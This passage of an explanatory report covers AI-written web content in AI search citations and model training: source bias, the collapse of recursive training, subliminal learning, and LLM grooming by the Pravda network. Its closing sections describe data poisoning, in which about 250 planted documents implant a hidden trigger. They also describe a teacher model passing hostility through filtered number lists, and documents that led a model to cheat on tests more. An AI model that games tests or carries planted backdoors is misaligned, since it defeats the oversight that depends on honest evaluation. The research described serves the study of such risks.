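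Their experiment dates from 2024, and today's agents can search a whole project and run the code, so they may notice more contradictions. The newer experiments don't show whether they do, because OpenWiki's page on the access program described the code correctly, and Gloaguen and colleagues did not plant false statements in their context files. Their finding that agents follow instructions closely is still concerning, because an agent that adopts a tool after a single mention may accept a wrong command just as readily.

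Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated context files for now and limiting human-written ones to instructions that agents won't find in the project's other documentation. Shorter files should also be easier to review. De Macedo and da Costa's system, Reversa, instead generates documentation for old software that has none. It links each statement to the code, marks its confidence in each one, and lists questions that only a person can answer. In a trial on a cash machine program written in COBOL, it produced 517 statements and ten open questions. Reversa assigned the confidence marks itself, and the trial ended before anyone had checked whether the rewritten program behaved like the original.

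## How AI answers reuse AI-written pages

An AI search system answering a question about a vacuum cleaner can only compare web pages, and language models may have written several of them. It can't check those pages against the product itself, the way a coding agent can often check a manual against the code.

### From a question to an answer to a new page

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which cordless vacuum cleaner runs longest on one charge. The system turns the question into one or more search queries, and a program called a retriever finds matching documents in an index of the web. Some retrievers match words, and others, called dense retrievers, match meaning. A ranker sorts the documents, and a language model receives the few highest-ranked ones and writes an answer with links to some of them.

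Suppose one candidate is a generated review with an invented battery life of 90 minutes. If the retriever or ranker favours the way language models write, the review moves up the list. If it is among the five pages that reach the model, its figure is one of five instead of one of hundreds. The model may then shorten "up to 90 minutes, according to one review" to "90 minutes". If a blogger turns the answer into a buying guide, a second page has the same figure, and the next search can find both.

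Readers seldom interrupt this reuse by checking an AI answer's sources. *User First Intelligence* (Pagadala, 2026) cites a finding that people click a link inside an AI summary in 1% of visits. Mitra and colleagues point out that search engines use clicks to learn which results people found useful, so rankings may get worse when people stop clicking.

Researchers have studied this process most closely in Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above the ordinary search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all queries and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Nearly 30% of the domains cited in the overviews were missing from the first page of ordinary results, so a page can be cited without ranking well there. The cited pages did not support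 11.0% of the overviews' claims.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) found that overviews appeared for 96.4% of its medical questions but cited only 44.4% of the top five ordinary results. The overviews leaned towards commercial health publishers at the expense of academic and government sites, and the pages they cited scored lower than the ordinary results on four of six credibility criteria. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, rated the cited domains as more credible than the results beside them. The medical subject may explain the difference, because Google designed its ordinary ranking to put high-quality health sources first, which makes those results hard to improve on. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) found more low-credibility sources and fewer little-known sources in AI search than in ordinary search.

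Agnoli and colleagues also found that an overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported its statements. A model can give a correct answer from what it learned in training and attach a link that doesn't support it, or it can faithfully summarise a page that is wrong.

### How many of the cited pages AI wrote

Counts of AI-written pages among the sources AI answers cite vary even more than counts for the web as a whole. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search products and ran the cited pages through the Pangram detector. Graphite's *AI Search Collapse* includes a count of the pages ChatGPT cited for about a thousand questions, most of them requests to compare products, places or people. Ong (2025), in *AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing*, used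 a detector built by Ahrefs, the search marketing company where Ong works. Bernstein (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews cite AI-written pages more than human ones*, gives the detailed Ahrefs results.

| Source | Product | What counts as AI text | Share of cited pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity | Text that Pangram rates as likely or highly likely AI | About 16% |
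| Graphite | ChatGPT | Text that GPTZero labels as AI or mixed | 38.9% in January 2026, 42.7% in June |
| Ong; Bernstein | Google AI Overviews | Depends on the treatment of mixed text | 3.6% wholly AI, 87.8% mixed, 8.6% wholly human |

Ong's headline is true only if mixed pages count as AI text. The Ahrefs detector also found some AI text on about 74% of a general sample of 900,000 web pages, roughly double the share that Dolezal and colleagues, using Pangram, found on new websites. The Ahrefs detector evidently counts much lighter AI editing than Pangram does, makes more mistakes, or both.

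Allaham and Diakopoulos found that AI-generated pages made up 27.8% of Copilot's citations, 14.7% of Gemini's, 9.4% of Perplexity's and 7.3% of ChatGPT's. These shares are probably too low, because they seem to be percentages of all the pages each product cited, including those whose text the researchers couldn't extract (27% overall). The detector also missed 31% of the articles in a test set from seven sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed cited pages at the same rate, the overall share would be closer to 23% than to the measured 16%.

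Graphite's January figure for ChatGPT is still about five times as high, partly because of the questions asked. When Graphite asked for advice, such as how to improve a personal brand, 20.6% of the cited pages contained AI text, compared with 41.1% when it asked for comparisons. Sellers have a reason to mass-produce pages about the best running shoes, but little reason to do so about a Senate committee. For politics, health and the environment, the four products relied heavily on Wikipedia and government websites, and 97% of the AI-generated pages came from outside the 25 most-cited sites.

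The increase Graphite measured between January and June is more informative than either figure alone, because Graphite used the same questions and detector both times. According to Particle.news' *Study Finds AI-Written Articles Now Roughly Equal Human Output Online*, Graphite reported in 2025 that people had written 82% of the articles chatbots cited, but that figure can't be used to extend the trend backwards because it came from a different detector and different questions.

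### Whether search systems favour AI text

AI pages can make up a large share of citations because there are many of them or because the system favours them. Let x be the AI share of the pages that could answer a question, and let b be the preference, or how many times as likely the system is to cite an AI page as a human one. Then:

AI share of cited pages = bx / (bx + 1 − x)

Suppose x is 0.24, Visokay and colleagues' estimate of the AI share of all web pages, and b is 1.5, meaning the system cites AI pages 1.5 times as readily as other pages. Out of 100 candidate pages, the 24 AI pages then count as 36 and the other 76 count as 76, so the AI share of citations is 36/112, or 32%. It would be 24% if the system had no preference (b = 1) and 14% if it cited AI pages half as readily (b = 0.5). The 32% isn't an estimate for any real product, because the candidates for a real question aren't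 a random sample of the web and b differs between systems.

In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) first reported that retrievers favor AI-written text, which they named source bias. They had a language model rewrite human passages without changing the meaning, then searched a mix of both versions. Xion and Nejdl (2026) reproduced the result in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*. In a collection of scientific texts, one retriever put a correct human passage first for about 15% of queries and a correct AI rewrite first for about 25%. Across four retrievers and two collections, the AI version came first between 1.07 and 1.7 times as often as the human one. The gap was much smaller over the first five results, which matters here because an AI answer usually draws on several pages.

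Xion and Nejdl then tested retrievers at an earlier stage of training, and the preference for AI text was no longer consistent. One of them, Contriever, favoured human text in both collections but switched to favouring AI text in both after further training on MS MARCO, a standard set of search questions with passages that people had marked as relevant. The bias therefore seems to come from training, so developers may be able to reduce it by training differently.

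Researchers disagree about why retrievers learn to prefer AI text. Dai and colleagues suggested that AI text has a more focused meaning and less noise, which makes it easier to match to a query. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes the bias to predictable wording, but Xion and Nejdl found no consistent link between predictability and what a retriever preferred. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) proposes that retrievers learn to look for surface features of the passages people mark as relevant, and that AI text shares those features.

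These experiments used AI text from Llama 2, a model from 2023, and compared passages only on wording and meaning. A commercial search engine can also use links and a site's reputation, which may work against AI text. In Graphite's Google data, published by the broadcaster KEYT, AI had written about 14% of the articles in the results but only 7% of those in first place. The AI Overviews above those results may not disfavor AI text in the same way. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that overviews cited AI-generated documents more often than human ones, even at the same search rank. Most of the difference came from cited pages that were missing from the search results the researchers collected. The study covered sensitive subjects such as health and finance, and one of its four authors runs a company that sells an AI detector.

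Language models may also favour AI text when they choose between options. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025), Laurito and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of products, scientific papers or films, with one option described by a person and the other by a model. The models often chose the option with the AI description. To check whether the AI descriptions were simply better, the researchers also asked people to choose. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Systems Often Prefer AI-Written Content, Study Finds*, people chose the AI-described products less often than the models did. The team warned of a "gate tax", where sellers and applicants might have to pay for AI writing to get past AI gatekeepers.

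*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, a later experiment by Xu, Li and Jiang, tested whether models favour CVs they wrote themselves. Feedbagel's *Study Finds AI Hiring Tools Favor AI-Generated Resumes Over Human-Written Ones* reports this self-preference as 67% to 82% for the main models. In both experiments the model had to choose one text, whereas a search system can cite both pages, so the percentages can't serve as values of b.

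### Ten pages that agree

It is reasonable to trust a claim more when several sources make it, but only if they had some way of finding out separately whether it was true. Suppose a website is three times as likely to publish a claim if the claim is true as if it is false. Finding the claim there triples its odds of being true. If ten such websites each looked into the matter independently and all published the claim, its odds are multiplied by 59,049. If nine of them copied the tenth, the odds only triple, because the nine would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true.

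If a surprising claim starts with a 1% chance of being true, ten independent sources raise that chance to 99.8%, while one source and nine copies raise it to only 2.9%. A reader who counts links would see ten in both cases.

Generated pages usually fall between these extremes. Ten articles by the same model may draw on different sources but repeat an error the model learned in training. Newspapers have long reprinted agency reports, but readers could often recognise a reprint by its identical wording. A language model rewords what it copies, so the pages look independent to a reader and may get past a filter that removes near-identical text. The made-up command react-codeshift appeared in 237 repositories, which would look like strong evidence of a real tool to anyone who didn't trace them to one batch of generated files.

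*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026), a study from the search company Naver, simulated a web that fills up with such rewrites. For each of 1,000 questions, the researchers collected ten pages through Google. They then had a small language model, GPT-5-nano, write twenty articles, each from a random combination of those pages, with instructions to write like a search marketing specialist. They added these articles to the original ten pages one at a time and tried two rankers, one that matches words and one that uses a language model.

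When AI articles made up half the pool, they took 68% of the top ten places with the word-matching ranker and 76% with the other ranker. At two-thirds of the pool, they took about 80% of the places and 82% to 87% of the citations. In the formula, b was between 1.5 and 3.2 for a place in the top ten. But there was a good reason to rank the AI articles higher. A stronger model that checked the documents judged 67% of them correct, compared with 52% of the original pages, probably because each AI article combined material from several pages.

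The answers stayed about as accurate as before, at 68% to 70%, but most of their citations now led to rewrites of the same ten pages. An answer with five links might therefore depend on a single original source. If that source was wrong, all five linked pages could repeat the error, and their agreement would make it hard to notice.

### A simulation of models reading their own answers

In Yu's simulation, AI articles drew on the original web pages, while in Graphite's, a model's own answers became sources for its later answers. Graphite advises companies on how to appear in AI search, so it gains from public interest in the subject, and Axios reports in *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* that the research is not peer-reviewed. Graphite has also released an academic version, *RAG Collapse* (2026), named after retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved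 documents.

Each run began with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for a question. A model wrote ten answers from those pages, then turned one into an online article. In the most realistic version, the article joined the pool of pages, a search tool picked the ten most relevant passages from the pool, and the model answered again, for up to 30 rounds. Graphite counted answers to comparison questions as collapsed when all ten named exactly the same things, and answers to requests for advice as collapsed when every sampled pair said essentially the same thing.

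Of 1,528 runs with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 79.6% ended in collapse. The rate was about 75% in the realistic version. When one question asked for the best streamers on Twitch, a video platform, the first ten answers varied. Five rounds later, all ten named the same people, including a streamer who had appeared in only half of the first answers. Another who had appeared often was gone. When Graphite repeated the run, different streamers remained each time, so the final list depended largely on which answers became articles early.

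Replacing one article was enough to start the process. In the version that replaced one source per round, the share of comparison questions that had collapsed rose from about 3% at the start to 23% after the first replacement.

The simulation also found a strong preference for articles based on the model's own answers, but little or no preference for AI text in general. Models cited articles based on their own answers 38.9% of the time, other AI-written sources 9.4%, and human-written sources 7.4%. After Graphite adjusted for quality, AI authorship made no difference among the other sources, but articles based on the model's own answers were still cited at a rate about 26 percentage points higher. Graphite couldn't tell whether this came from the writing style or the content, since each article gives the answer the model would have given anyway.

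The real web differs from the simulation in ways that should slow the collapse. Other people keep publishing, and an article based on one chatbot answer has to outrank thousands of older pages before a search tool finds it. Commercial products may also filter out near-duplicates. OpenAI told Axios that it is "constantly refining" its search indexing and ranking, but that doesn't show whether it does anything to limit the reuse of its own models' text. Some convergence is also welcome, because everyone who asks when a shop closes should get the same answer. The results matter most for questions without a single correct answer, such as where to eat. A restaurant could disappear from those answers for reasons unrelated to its food.

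### Grokipedia in chatbot answers

Citations of Grokipedia can be counted more directly, without a detector, because Grok writes every entry and the web address identifies the site. In January 2026, the *Guardian* asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, more than a dozen questions and found nine citations of Grokipedia. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* says ChatGPT cited it for claims about the Iranian government's ties to a telecommunications company and in answers about the British historian Richard Evans. heise's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* adds that Grokipedia material appeared in answers from Anthropic's Claude. But heise writes that ChatGPT did not list Grokipedia as a source, which contradicts Engadget's account. The nine citations show that ChatGPT uses Grokipedia, but not how often, because a journalist chose the questions.

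In a much larger count, Ahrefs found references to Grokipedia in more than 263,000 ChatGPT responses to 13.6 million prompts, according to a report in *The Verge* reproduced in beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn't the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk's Grokipedia*. That is about 1.9% of responses, compared with about 21% for the English Wikipedia. Grokipedia was about three months old at the time. The prompts came from Ahrefs' own testing and may not resemble what people ask, but Ahrefs used the same prompts for both encyclopedias.

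The average does not show how much weight each citation carries. The head of BrightEdge, another search marketing company, told *The Verge* that AI Overviews typically cite Grokipedia alongside several other sources, while ChatGPT often lists it among the first. Many of the citations appeared in answers to obscure or very specific questions. There may be few other pages to contradict a mistake on such questions, and readers are unlikely to know the answers already.

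### Text planted for AI systems to read

Unlike Grokipedia, the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, may be intended for machines rather than people. It republishes claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media channels in dozens of languages, largely by automatic translation. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year, although the sites were awkward to use and had few visitors. The non-profit inferred that the articles were intended for search crawlers and AI developers' data collectors, and called the practice "LLM grooming".

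A month later NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. About a third of the answers repeated the claim. In August 2025, Alyukov and colleagues published a test of four chatbots in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They found false claims in about 5% of answers and references to Pravda sites in about 8%. They argued that chatbots cite these sites mainly when asked about a data void, a subject on which reputable sources have published little or nothing.

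The two tests used different kinds of prompts. NewsGuard chose only claims that the network had pushed, and some of its prompts assumed the claim was true or asked for an article promoting it. Its results show how chatbots handle difficult cases, but they are a poor guide to what an ordinary user sees. Neither test can settle whether the network's owners are deliberately targeting AI systems, because a chatbot would cite a page the same way whether it was written for that purpose or happened to fill a gap in coverage. Both explanations could also be true, since someone who wanted to influence chatbots would do well to write about subjects that nobody else covers.

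The simulation by Yu and colleagues fits the data-void explanation. In a second experiment, they added articles in which a model had replaced names and facts with plausible false ones. Even when these articles made up two-thirds of the pool, they took only 19% of the top ten places under the word-matching ranker and almost none under the ranker based on a language model. They received at most 0.5% of the citations. This suggests that planted falsehoods do badly against good sources, but the simulation did not test questions where the answering model could find only planted text, because the ten original pages were always available.

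Companies also write for AI systems, and more openly. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation. Axios describes companies that publish rankings with their own product at the top or pay people to post about it on Reddit. In a 2024 paper that helped popularise the term, Aggarwal and colleagues tested ways of rewriting a page and reported that the best ones raised its visibility in AI answers by up to 40%. That figure comes mostly from a test system the researchers built. The advantage should also shrink if every competitor rewrites its pages too.

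The sites that marketers can usefully target vary by AI product. In the Ahrefs data that Pagadala analysed, video and community sites made up a median of 21% of citations in Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, but between 0.6% and 9.2% in ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini. Paid Reddit posts would therefore probably reach Google's AI search answers more easily than ChatGPT's answers.

No one has published a count of how many AI recommendations such marketing has changed. Graphite's higher AI share for comparison questions could reflect heavy marketing, or ordinary publishers using AI to write shopping guides. The data-void problem applies here too, since a company that sells accounting software for dentists may have written the only comparison there is, while a phone maker's own ranking competes with hundreds of independent reviews. Google updated its policy against mass-produced pages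 designed to manipulate search results, but a single self-promoting list on a company's own site is harder to treat as spam, and every statement in it may be true.

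## What happens when models train on AI-written text

AI-written pages reach later models through training as well as search. Researchers have studied two effects of such training. A model may lose variety and accuracy, which is known as model collapse, or it may take on the behaviour of the model that wrote the text. Most of the experiments used material quite unlike ordinary web pages, so how far their results apply to the web has to be judged separately for each effect.

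### How a chain of models forgets rare things

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) made model collapse widely known. It describes a chain in which each model trains on text written by the previous one, and identifies three kinds of error that build up. A limited sample of text misses some rare words and facts, a model may be too simple to represent everything in the sample, and the training procedure may fail to find the best version of the model. The chain loses rare material first, and eventually its output has little in common with the original text and usually far less variety.

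Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose a collection of a million sentences mentions a rare disease once, and a model learns that frequency exactly. If it then writes a million sentences of its own, the chance that none of them mentions the disease is more than one in three. If none does, the next model in the chain cannot learn about it.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how fast words disappear when each model trains only on its predecessor's output. By their formula, a word that appears once in the original text has about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations. A word that appears ten times has an 82% chance, and one that appears a hundred times is almost certain to survive.

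The same loss can be calculated for the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that describes, for example, people's heights. The curve has a mean μ and a variance σ², which measures how spread out the values are. A very simple model estimates both from a sample of n values. The standard method, maximum likelihood, chooses the curve that makes the sample most probable. Its estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean, x̄:

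s² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

On average this is too low, because x̄ comes from the same values and therefore lies closer to them than the true mean does. The size of the shortfall follows from an identity:

Σ(xᵢ − μ)² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² + n(x̄ − μ)²

The left side is nσ² on average. The last term is σ² on average, because the mean of n values has a variance of σ²/n. This leaves (n − 1)σ² for the middle term, so s² is (1 − 1/n)σ² on average. If the next model draws n new values from the fitted curve and fits a curve to those, it loses the same fraction again. After t generations:

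expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^t × σ²

With n = 100, 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations. With n = 10,000, 99% remains.

These figures are averages over many chains, and a few chains with unusually high variance pull them up. With n = 100, a typical chain keeps only about 13% of its original variance. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the average, but Suresh and colleagues prove that the variance of an individual chain still shrinks to zero. The number of generations this takes grows roughly in proportion to n.

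Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, Meta's OPT-125m. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation of every passage, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. Without any original text, later models became clearly worse at predicting real articles. When each generation also saw a random 10% of the original text, the models became only slightly worse. In one example, the ninth-generation model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The model trained on real articles had not done well on that prompt either. It contradicted itself by describing an 18th-century church that dated from the late 19th century.

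The method of generating text probably made the decline steeper, because each model searched for highly probable continuations instead of drawing words at random, and highly probable text is less varied from the start. Adding a penalty on repeated phrases made the later models perform even worse.

### Keeping the old data

In these chains, each model's output replaces the earlier text, but new web pages join the old ones. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two cases. They trained small language models on a collection of simple children's stories and had each model write a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the models became worse at predicting the original kind of story with each generation. When the team added the new stories to all the earlier ones, the error stayed level or fell. (GPT-3.5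 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" data in this experiment came from a model.)

A simpler model that can be solved exactly shows why. It fits a linear relationship to noisy data, and each generation produces new data from the fitted relationship, with fresh noise. If E is the first model's expected error, the error after t generations is:

replacing old data: E × t

keeping old data: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²), which never exceeds E × π²/6, or about 1.64E

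After 100 generations, the error has grown a hundredfold if new data replace the old, and by 63% if the old data are kept. With replacement, every generation adds its noise in full. When the old data are kept, generation i supplies only 1/i of the training set, so its noise adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error. The error stays bounded even though the original data make up only 1% of the total after 100 generations.

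Keeping old data worked less well for images. In the same study, the error of models that generate faces kept rising slowly, and the pictures lost details such as glasses. Martínez, Hernández and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Internet*, had seen much worse results. They kept about a thousand photographs of flowers and added generated pictures in each round, and the fourth model could no longer produce an acceptable flower. The decline was slower when they added half as many generated pictures. Their model was simple and the collection tiny, but the result shows that keeping the original data does not always prevent decline.

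AI text can still do harm when the error is limited. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. If a fixed share of the data is systematically wrong, collecting more of the same mixture can't remove the error. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' finding that the error need not keep growing from one generation to the next, because an error can stop shrinking without growing.

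### Eight definitions of collapse

*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions of model collapse across 28 papers. Some count any increase in error as collapse, while others require the increase to be catastrophic or to continue without limit. Several concern the range of the output, such as whether rare material disappears or invented material appears.

Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same result shows model collapse. In one experiment, a face-image generator's error doubled within five generations and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had increased, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues called it evidence against collapse because the error had stopped increasing.

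Schaeffer and colleagues consider a catastrophic decline unlikely, because developers keep old data, collect more of it and improve their filters. In the simplest chain, with data on the scale of all public text, total collapse would take trillions of models. But they expect some rare material to disappear, and say that nobody knows how much or how quickly. (Schaeffer also co-wrote the paper by Gerstgrasser, so the two aren't independent.)

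The trillions figure includes only sampling error and describes the point at which all variety has gone, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. Rare material disappears much earlier, and a model's average score would barely change as a result. A model could lose everything it had learned about a disease mentioned in one sentence in a million and still predict ordinary text just as well. The loss matters most to people who ask about rare diseases, small languages or little-used software.

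### Evidence from real web pages

No deployed model is publicly known to have become worse because of AI text in its pretraining data, but a modest decline in quality could easily go unnoticed. Developers rarely publish their training data, and they have little reason to train a large model twice, with and without AI-written pages, to measure the difference. New models also differ from old ones in size, methods and data, so their better test scores don't rule out harm from AI text.

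Penedo and colleagues came close to a direct test in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). They trained small models separately on each of 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, the web archive used for most estimates of AI's share of the web. Phrases typical of ChatGPT became much more common in snapshots from 2023 onwards, yet models trained on the newest snapshots did at least as well as those from older ones. The comparison ended in 2024, when probably fewer than a tenth of pages contained AI text. It also covered only one generation of models and used general tests, which would miss the loss of rare knowledge.

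Filtering out AI text also has risks. *SynthSentry* (2026) describes a way to find such text in training data and tests whether removing it helps. The suspect text had not lowered accuracy, so there was no loss to repair, and the test mainly showed the danger of removing too much. Based on the detector errors that Visokay and colleagues measured, a developer who deleted every page that Open Pangram flags would lose more than a quarter of human-written bilingual pages, along with some of the variety that the filter should protect.

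In *Machine-generated Text Detection Prevents Language Model Collapse* (2025), Drayson and colleagues used a detector of AI-written text to make text that looked human more likely to enter the next training set, without deleting anything. This prevented collapse in models of up to 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), but it depends on having enough human text and a detector that can recognise it.

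Most experiments use a single chain of models, but the web contains text from many different models. Dolezal and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the decline occurs in such a mixture. One model may retain information that another has lost, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that variety among models slows the loss. According to *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025), models can learn things from each other that were missing from their own data, but can also become more alike.

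*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows mathematically that a model can avoid collapse even when it trains entirely on synthetic data, provided the model that supplies the data depends only on stable sources. For the web, this means that a page an AI system wrote from a good manual is less of a problem than one based on an earlier AI page with no link to an original source, although knowing that an AI wrote a page isn't enough to tell which kind it is.

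### Synthetic data that somebody has checked

Developers also generate training text on purpose. A model may rewrite messy web pages to make them clearer, write textbook chapters and exercises, or solve problems whose answers a program can check. Companies publish tools for this, such as the framework described in *NeMo Data Designer* (2026). In *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), Gunasekar and colleagues at Microsoft used generated textbooks and selected web code to train a small programming model that did as well as much larger ones.

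The effect of AI-written training text depends on its type and on how much ordinary text is mixed with it. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang and colleagues trained more than a thousand models on different mixtures. At the larger data sizes, models trained on one-third AI-rewritten web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same error five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Rewritten pages alone gave no such advantage, and generated textbooks alone gave clearly worse results on many kinds of text. Generated textbooks may do worse because they contain only what their model had already learned, whereas rewritten pages keep the facts of a human original.

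A model can improve by training on its own output when tests filter out most of the errors. Suppose it writes 100 programs, of which 40 are correct, and the tests pass all the correct ones and a tenth of the others. Of the 46 programs that pass, 40 are correct, or 87%. The next model therefore learns from examples that are correct much more often than the first model's output was. The added information comes from the tests, so the gain depends on how good they are.

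Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, found that selecting synthetic data with an imperfect checker can still prevent the decline caused by unselected synthetic data. This held in both of their tests, a mathematical task and news summarization. However, *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) concludes from a linear model and from experiments that the early gains level off, and may reverse, as the trained model moves towards what the checker treats as correct. False claims that the checker accepts also enter the training data.

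Programs and mathematics are the easiest to check. For ordinary web pages, developers mostly remove duplicates, spam and broken text, then use a classifier to estimate the quality of the rest. To build one version of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had a Llama model rate several hundred thousand pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier on those ratings. Models trained on the selected pages did better on tests of knowledge. However, this kind of filter selects pages that look instructive, so a clear, well-organised guide with one wrong command would probably pass.

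### Preferences hidden in number lists

Training on a model's output can also pass on its behaviour, even when the text seems unrelated to that behaviour. Cloud and colleagues (2025) call this *Subliminal Learning*. They told a "teacher" model from OpenAI that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After removing anything other than numbers, they trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the lists. The student named owls as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

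The team then used a teacher that had become broadly hostile after they trained it to write insecure code. They also filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with under 1% for students of teachers without this problem. This result matters more than the owl result because a reviewer who read every list would have found nothing wrong.

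Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to the two models' shared starting point. The teacher differs from the original model by a small change in its parameters. When a student starts with the same original parameters and is trained to imitate the teacher's output, its parameters tend to shift in the same direction as the teacher's, whatever the output is about. In their experiments, the trait usually did not pass to a student built on a different base model.

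Skills can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that was good at counting letters answered unrelated questions, and a student with the same base model trained on the answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose by about 17 percentage points, though it remained far below the teacher's 97.6%. A student with a different base model did not improve.

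Later papers disagree on whether the teacher and student models must share a base. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that three animal preferences did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen, two unrelated models. But in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), training on a million number lists from a Qwen model led a Llama student to name cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none. The same lists led a Qwen student to name cats in 57% to 80% of its answers.

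Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) made the most systematic comparison in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They varied what the teacher and student models had in common and counted how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every comparison student.

| Teacher and student (small Pythia models unless stated) | Students above every comparison student | Median gain among those students |
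|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models therefore happens, but it is usually weak. The medians cover only the students that stood out, so the average effect across all students was smaller still.

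The effect can be fragile too. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, link it to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters. In their tests, the effect vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions that preceded each question. One student model that had picked up a preference for wolves named them in about half its answers under the instructions used in training, but in only 13% with no instructions, slightly above the 9% before training. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training a whole model, so LoRA isn't always necessary, but their model was tiny by current standards.

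Ordinary web text transmits this kind of signal poorly because it comes from many models, people edit it, and a new model normally starts from random parameters that it shares with none of those models. The risk is greater when a company trains a model on text from a closely related model, which is common when companies deliberately use synthetic data.

Preferences may spread to a wider range of models through prose than through numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between unrelated models through ordinary prose, even after filtering. Prose can hint at a preference through tone or choice of examples, so the models may simply have learned from hints that the filter missed. The cause makes little difference to someone training a model on web pages, since the preferences can pass on either way.

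### Text about AI and the behaviour of later models

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) tested whether models pick up their behaviour from what their pretraining text says about AI. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying the amount of text about AI behaving well or badly. They gave each model short scenarios and had it choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one that offered some advantage.

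A model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected from choosing randomly between two options. Adding many documents about well-behaved AI to the training text lowered the rate to 9%. Adding documents about badly behaved AI instead raised it from 45%, but by a much smaller amount.

Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same further training as assistants. The differences shrank but did not disappear. This counts against Dolezal's expectation that pretraining text will hardly affect the later stages. Still, commercial developers do far more alignment training than this team could, and choosing an answer in a written scenario isn't the same as acting during a long task.

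In an earlier experiment, a team at Anthropic trained an existing model on invented documents that said Claude often cheats on tests but did not show how. The model cheated more afterwards. Further training, similar to that used for real products, removed the most blatant cheating, but some smaller differences remained.

Both teams wrote many documents about AI for their experiments. Most AI-written web pages are about other things, such as vacuum cleaners or software settings. These pages are examples of how AI systems write, including any habit of sounding certain about things they haven't checked. A later model might learn that habit from them, but neither experiment tested this. The results apply more directly to articles, fiction and research about AI, which both people and models write.

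### Planted documents

Someone may also publish text to change a model that will train on it, which is called data poisoning. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, about 250 planted documents were enough to implant a hidden response in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. Researchers had long assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make poisoning harder as datasets grew.

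The models learned a harmless response, producing nonsense when a particular phrase appeared and otherwise behaving normally. The study does not establish that so few documents could make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety training, or that the number needed stays the same for much larger models. The phrase was also rare, so no other text taught the models to respond to it differently. For a false claim about a well-known subject, the training data would also include thousands of accurate pages that contradict it.

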